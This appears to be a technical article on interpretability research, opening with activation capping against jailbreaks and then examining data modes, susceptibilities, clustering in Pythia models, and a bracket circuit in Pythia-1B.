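With $\tau = 5$, an activation at 2 rises to 5, while one at 7 doesn't change. Capping with the contrast vector at several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. Capping with the principal component was less effective in both models.

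A model far from the Assistant end will not necessarily do harm. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from that end, but the model gave more harmful responses as a demon. Across all the roles, position on the axis correlated only moderately with harmful responses, between 0.39 and 0.52.

Movement along such an axis also needs a baseline, because adding any vector that partly points along the axis moves the activations along it, even if the model does nothing with the change. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which steers with SAE directions and uses a similar axis, estimates this effect from random SAE directions. For each later layer, it fits a line relating how closely a direction points along the axis to how far adding that direction moves the activations along it. Only movement beyond what the line predicts suggests that a direction has a specific connection to the Assistant.

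The first component may not have the same meaning in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of the three main models, it did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the others, and the Assistant's own activations were not at either end. Steering along this component gave ambiguous results in the version of the model without chatbot training. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the contrast vector, which by construction measures the difference from the Assistant, regardless of which component comes first.

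## Measured responses: linking patterns in the data to parts of the model

Most of the studies so far decompose the data and the network separately, then look for matching directions. A group of researchers, most of them at the research organisation Timaeus, try to measure the connection directly by estimating how each part of a trained network would respond if a pattern became slightly more common in its training data. This requires a precise definition of a pattern.

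### The modes of a language

Chen and Murfet start from the probability $q(y\mid x)$ that a continuation $y$ follows a context $x$. These probabilities define a linear map, which turns each context into a list of probabilities for its continuations. They take the SVD of this map, weighting contexts by how often they occur. This is the same as decomposing the matrix with entries

$$M_{yx} = q(y\mid x)\,\sqrt{q(x)}$$

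where $q(x)$ is the probability of the context. Each mode pairs a context pattern with a continuation pattern. Unlike Zhao and Thrampoulidis's matrix, this one takes frequencies into account.

The simplest mode is a pair of words that occur only together. Suppose "Faso" always follows "Burkina" and never follows any other word. The pair's entry is then the only nonzero one in its row and column, so the pair forms its own mode. The mode's singular value is the square root of the pair's probability, which is 0.001 if "Burkina" is one word in a million. A pair 100 times as common has a singular value only 10 times as large.

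If several contexts always lead to the same word, and that word never follows anything else, the contexts share one mode. By the same calculation, the mode's singular value is the square root of the contexts' total probability. Chen and Murfet's formula for this case has an extra factor, the square root of the number of contexts. This must be a mistake, because the formula can then give values above 1, and the singular values of $M$ are at most 1.

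They also computed modes from the Pile, the text collection behind the Pythia models, using 15,000 to 25,000 documents and sequences of one to three tokens:

| Context length | Some contexts with the largest entries | Main continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | "Additionally", "Similarly", "370" | a comma |
| 2 tokens | "in response", "in order", "were subjected" | "to" |
| 2 tokens | "(ii", "(v" | a closing bracket |
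| 3 tokens | "population is 383" | ", and the" |

These calculations weight every context equally, however rare, so the singular values are not on the theory's scale. The mode for "to" has a singular value of 46.2, which about 2,100 contexts always followed by "to" would produce. Equal weights also let rare contexts rank at the top. The size of the entry for "370" implies that a comma followed it every time in the sample, but a one-token context needed only five occurrences to be included, so this could easily be chance.

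### Small modes and the shape of the loss

A language has far more modes than a network can learn. Chen and Murfet ask whether the small modes affect the local learning coefficient, a common measure of how complex a trained network is. Near the trained weights, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks, and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. If the loss rises steeply in all $d$ directions, $\lambda = d/2$. If there are two weights, $u$ and $v$, and the loss is $u^2$, then $\lambda$ is ½ instead of 1, because the data constrain only $u$.

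Researchers estimate $\lambda$ with a random walk through nearby weight settings. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss, a pull back towards the trained weights, and random noise. The estimate is the average rise in loss during the walk, relative to the loss at the trained weights, multiplied by a constant $n\beta$ that controls how strongly the walk favours low loss.

Chen and Murfet then replace the true distribution of text with a simplified one that keeps only the larger modes. They prove that the estimate hardly changes, under certain conditions. With a constant step size and large samples, the two estimates differ by less than about

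$$\frac{n\beta\, Q A}{\gamma/(n\beta) - M} + 2\,n\beta\, B$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are upper bounds on how much dropping the small modes changes the gradient and the loss. $Q$ and $M$ are upper bounds on how fast the loss and its gradient can change as the weights move, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the pull. Experiments on Pythia-6.9B used $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 300$. With these settings, if $Q=10$ and $M=20$, the difference would be less than $10A + 20B$.

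The theorem requires $M$ to be below 30 with these settings, and nobody knows whether that is true of large language models. Chen and Murfet found no measurements for them, and the figure they cite for a small image network is 150. More importantly, the theorem assumes that $A$ and $B$ are small, which means that the network is insensitive to the small modes. It then shows that the estimate is insensitive to them too. Chen and Murfet give only informal reasons to expect the network's insensitivity. For example, a network with limited capacity can't memorise every rare word pair, and it has trouble learning fine distinctions before broad ones.

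If the conditions hold, the estimate is sensitive only to common patterns when $n\beta$ is low, and it becomes sensitive to rarer ones as $n\beta$ increases.

### Predicting a response from random fluctuations

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, use the same kind of random walk to study individual parts of a network, such as attention heads. They define the susceptibility of a component $C$ to a token $y$ in context $x$ as

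$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big]$$

The covariance is over nearby weight settings $w$. $L$ is the average loss on all text, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on this one token, and $\phi_C$ is the rise in average loss when only the weights of $C$ change. So the susceptibility measures whether changes to $C$ that harm the network overall also harm this prediction.

Suppose two equally likely changes to a head's weights raise the average loss by 0.1 and 0.3, and raise the loss on one token by 0.2 and 1.0. The last term in the formula is then 0.1 for the first change and 0.7 for the second, the covariance is 0.03, and the susceptibility is −0.03. The head seems to help predict that token, which Baker and colleagues call expression. If the first change instead leaves the token's loss unchanged and the second lowers it by 0.4, the susceptibility is +0.03. They call this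 suppression, because the head seems to make the token less likely.

The formula also predicts how the average of $\phi_C$ responds to a change in the data. Adding a small extra share $h$ of the pair $xy$ to the training data changes the average loss from $L$ to $L + h(\ell_{xy} - L)$. This makes some weight settings more likely in the random walk and others less likely, which changes the average of $\phi_C$. The rate of that change with respect to $h$, divided by $n\beta$, is the susceptibility. Physicists use the same relation to predict a magnet's response to a weak field from its random fluctuations without one.

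The method is practical because it doesn't require retraining the network. But its prediction is about an idealised random walk around the current weights, and ordinary training on the altered data might change the network differently.

### From tokens to modes

Because covariances add up, a susceptibility can be split into contributions from modes. In simpler notation, the formula that Gordon and colleagues derive is

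$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{i,j} p_{ij}(x,y)\; r_{ij} - k$$

Here $\chi_{xy}$ lists the susceptibilities of all components, and $i$ and $j$ index the modes. The coefficient $p_{ij}(x,y)$ depends only on the data and is large if $x$ fits context pattern $i$ and $y$ fits continuation pattern $j$. The vector $r_{ij}$ is the network's response to that combination of patterns, and the vector $k$ is the same for every token.

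Two tokens that follow their contexts for the same reasons have similar coefficients and similar susceptibilities, so a group of tokens with similar susceptibilities might correspond to a mode that the network has learned. But tokens can also have similar susceptibilities because the network has not learned the mode that distinguishes them.

A sum of this kind exists for any complete set of perpendicular patterns, including randomly chosen ones, so the formula alone is not evidence that modes matter in the network. Modes would be a better choice than random patterns if a few of them accounted for most of each token's susceptibility, and only measurements can show whether they do.

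### Finding the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues tested their method on a small transformer whose circuits earlier studies had identified. It has 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads, with no fully connected layers. Its best-understood part is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. For example, a patent might mention "Prior Art" and later repeat the word "Prior". Heads in the first layer add information to each token about the one before it. Induction heads in the second layer use this information to find the token that followed "Prior" the first time, and predict "Art".

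They measured susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets and arranged them in a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then computed the principal components separately for each layer:

| Component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 99.1% | where words begin and end |
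| 2 | 1.8% | 0.4% | repeated sequences versus word endings |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.1% | closing brackets, less clearly |

In the second component, the five heads of the induction circuit had positive entries and the other eleven had negative ones. If signs were assigned at random, with both kinds in each layer, they would match the known circuit in both layers about once in 16,000 tries. The same match appeared in three more networks trained from other random starts. This is good evidence that the method can link a pattern in text to the heads that process it, even though the component accounts for very little of the variance.

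The result is better evidence about which heads belong together than about what each one does. The first component has similar entries for all heads, so the second, being perpendicular to it, has to be positive for some heads and negative for others. Baker and colleagues conclude that the circuit tends to express repeated sequences while the other heads suppress them. But on patent texts, one of the two induction heads also shifted towards suppression for repeated sequences, though less than the other second-layer heads that suppressed them, so the two groups may differ only in degree.

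In the heads and datasets that Baker and colleagues compared, a token's susceptibility had almost no correlation with how its loss changed when they removed the head. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information. The weak correlation also means that a high susceptibility doesn't show that a prediction depends on the head.

Each layer has only eight heads, so each matrix has at most eight singular vectors. The text has a vast number of modes, so each singular vector must combine many of them. Baker and colleagues don't expect principal components alone to be enough for larger models, which respond to more complex patterns.

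### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues therefore looked for clusters of similar tokens instead of a few leading directions. They took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 parts of the Pile, 780,000 in total, and measured the susceptibility of 32 components of Pythia-14M to each one. They then subtracted each token's average over the 32 components to remove a pattern common to all tokens, which is similar to the dominant first component in the smaller model.

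Next, they linked each token to the 45 others with the most similar susceptibilities, giving closer pairs stronger links. They judged a possible cluster by its conductance, which is roughly

$$\frac{\text{total strength of links that leave the group}}{\text{total strength of all links of its members}}$$

Conductance is about 1 for a random group, because nearly all its links lead outside the group, and much lower for a well-separated cluster. The algorithm starts from a random token, searches its neighbourhood for a group with low conductance, sets aside the tokens it has dealt with, and repeats. It found 510 clusters averaging 976 tokens each, so they cover at most 64% of the sample.

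The clusters often reflect a token's function and not just its identity. An asterisk for multiplication belongs to different clusters from one that marks italics, and opening and closing quotation marks are also separate, but "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster. Some clusters form a sequence. In web code, for example, separate clusters cover the opening bracket of a tag, its name, its attributes and the closing tag. A language model wrote the descriptions and people reviewed them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their members.

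Gordon and colleagues tested whether the clusters depend on the shape of the loss by repeating the analysis with random noise in the weights, without favouring low-loss settings. They still found 288 clusters, but these were smaller, contained less varied tokens, and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. The shape of the loss therefore adds information, but much of the clustering doesn't require it.

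An untrained copy of the network would be another useful control. Earlier work on the 3-million-parameter model found that responses to patterns are small at the start of training and then grow. But the clustering method rescales every component to the same variance, so even small responses could form clusters.

#### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature found by sparse autoencoders. No sparse autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used ones trained on three layers of the larger Pythia-70M. A feature counted as a match if its activation at the chosen token was among the highest 10% in the surrounding text for at least 80% of the cluster's sampled examples. Most matching features reached the top 10% in less than 5% of examples from other clusters, so they were fairly specific.

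The match rate would be more informative if it were compared with the rate for groups of examples that share only their final token. Heap and colleagues found that many autoencoder features respond to one specific token, even in networks with random weights. Such a feature would match any cluster built around that token, whether or not the two methods had found the same computation. A low match rate would also be hard to interpret, because several autoencoder features can be active on the same token, while each token belongs to at most one cluster.

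#### Larger models

The clusters also persist in larger models. Gordon and colleagues kept the same groups of tokens but recalculated the links using susceptibilities from five larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In every model, the groups had conductance well below that of random groups. Shared tokens could again explain part of the difference, since random groups rarely consist of the same token.

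When they searched for clusters in the larger models from scratch, they found fewer, between 241 and 358. They suggest that sampling is harder in models with more weights, and that responses to more modes may blur the clusters together. The measurements are also expensive, at about $5,000 for a single checkpoint of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, according to Baker and colleagues.

#### Quanta

Michaud and colleagues proposed a similar idea in 2023. They look for "quanta", units of knowledge or skill that a model learns, in the gradients of the loss. According to Gordon and colleagues, Michaud's group builds a matrix in which each row is the gradient of the loss on one token, and defines the quanta through the matrix's SVD. Tokens belong together if the same changes to the weights would improve the model's predictions of them.

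A gradient has a number for every weight and describes the loss at one exact weight setting, whereas a susceptibility has a number for each component and averages over many nearby settings. The two would be formally related if the loss had no flat directions around the trained weights, but for neural networks it usually has many. Michaud and colleagues, who clustered gradients, write that "most clusters involve the prediction of the same token", whereas many of Gordon and colleagues' susceptibility clusters contain several different tokens. A full comparison is difficult because Michaud and colleagues did not publish all their clusters.

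### The missing link between clusters and modes

None of these experiments compares a cluster with a mode computed from text. To compute the modes in full, researchers would need the probability of every continuation in every context. Pythia's vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token contexts, and almost none of them occur in a training set. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the link between clusters and dominant modes as a hypothesis.

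The hypothesis is worth taking seriously. It predicts that tokens that follow a context for the same reason will cluster together, and many clusters fit this pattern. Some also resemble the modes that Chen and Murfet computed for short contexts, such as those for closing brackets. But other theories predict sensible clusters too. A network might group tokens by grammatical role without using the perpendicular patterns that an SVD returns. Eigenvectors of word co-occurrences are easier to test, because researchers can compute them from real text and compare them directly with a model's word vectors.

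Researchers could already run a partial test by computing the modes for contexts of one to three tokens, this time weighting contexts by frequency, and checking whether tokens in the same cluster have similar coefficients. They could also change how common a pattern is in the training text, retrain a small model, and see whether the components with the largest predicted responses change most. Gordon and colleagues mention follow-up work that uses susceptibilities in reverse, to choose data changes that would produce a desired change inside the model.

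### A bracket circuit in a billion-parameter model

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) compared the shape of the loss with a known circuit in a much larger model. They gave Pythia-1B strings of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] )", and had it predict the right closing bracket. They removed and replaced the outputs of its 144 attention heads and fully connected layers, and identified 26 that perform this task. When they removed the directions that keep track of open brackets, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at 58.4% or higher.

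They then measured how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in each component's weights, at 154 checkpoints. The effect of removing a component tended to rise and fall with this sensitivity between checkpoints, with a median correlation of 0.51. But most of this reflects a trend across the whole model, since the correlation was still 0.50 when they compared each component's sensitivity with the typical removal effect of all components instead of its own.

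Another measure, how sensitive the predictions are to scaling a component's output, tracked the effect of removing that component almost perfectly, at 0.97. This is less surprising, because removing a component is the same as scaling its output to zero.

At the end of training, ranking the components by their estimated local learning coefficients gave similar results to ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 for brackets in natural text, for which Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit.

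The study doesn't narrow the gap between clusters and modes, because it compares the shape of the loss with a circuit, not with patterns in the training text. But it raises a concern about how researchers measure susceptibilities. In Pythia-1B, the usual random walk moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. Susceptibilities rely on the same kind of walk, so if it moves the weights as far in those experiments, the susceptibilities partly describe networks that behave differently from the trained one. Gordon and colleagues used a modified version of the walk, so the problem may be smaller there. Measuring how much the predictions change during the walk would show whether it is.

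Bracket strings would also suit a test of the link to modes. Researchers choose the rules that generate the strings, so they know the probability of every continuation and can compute all the modes exactly for short strings. They could then train a small network on the strings and compare its susceptibility clusters with those modes.
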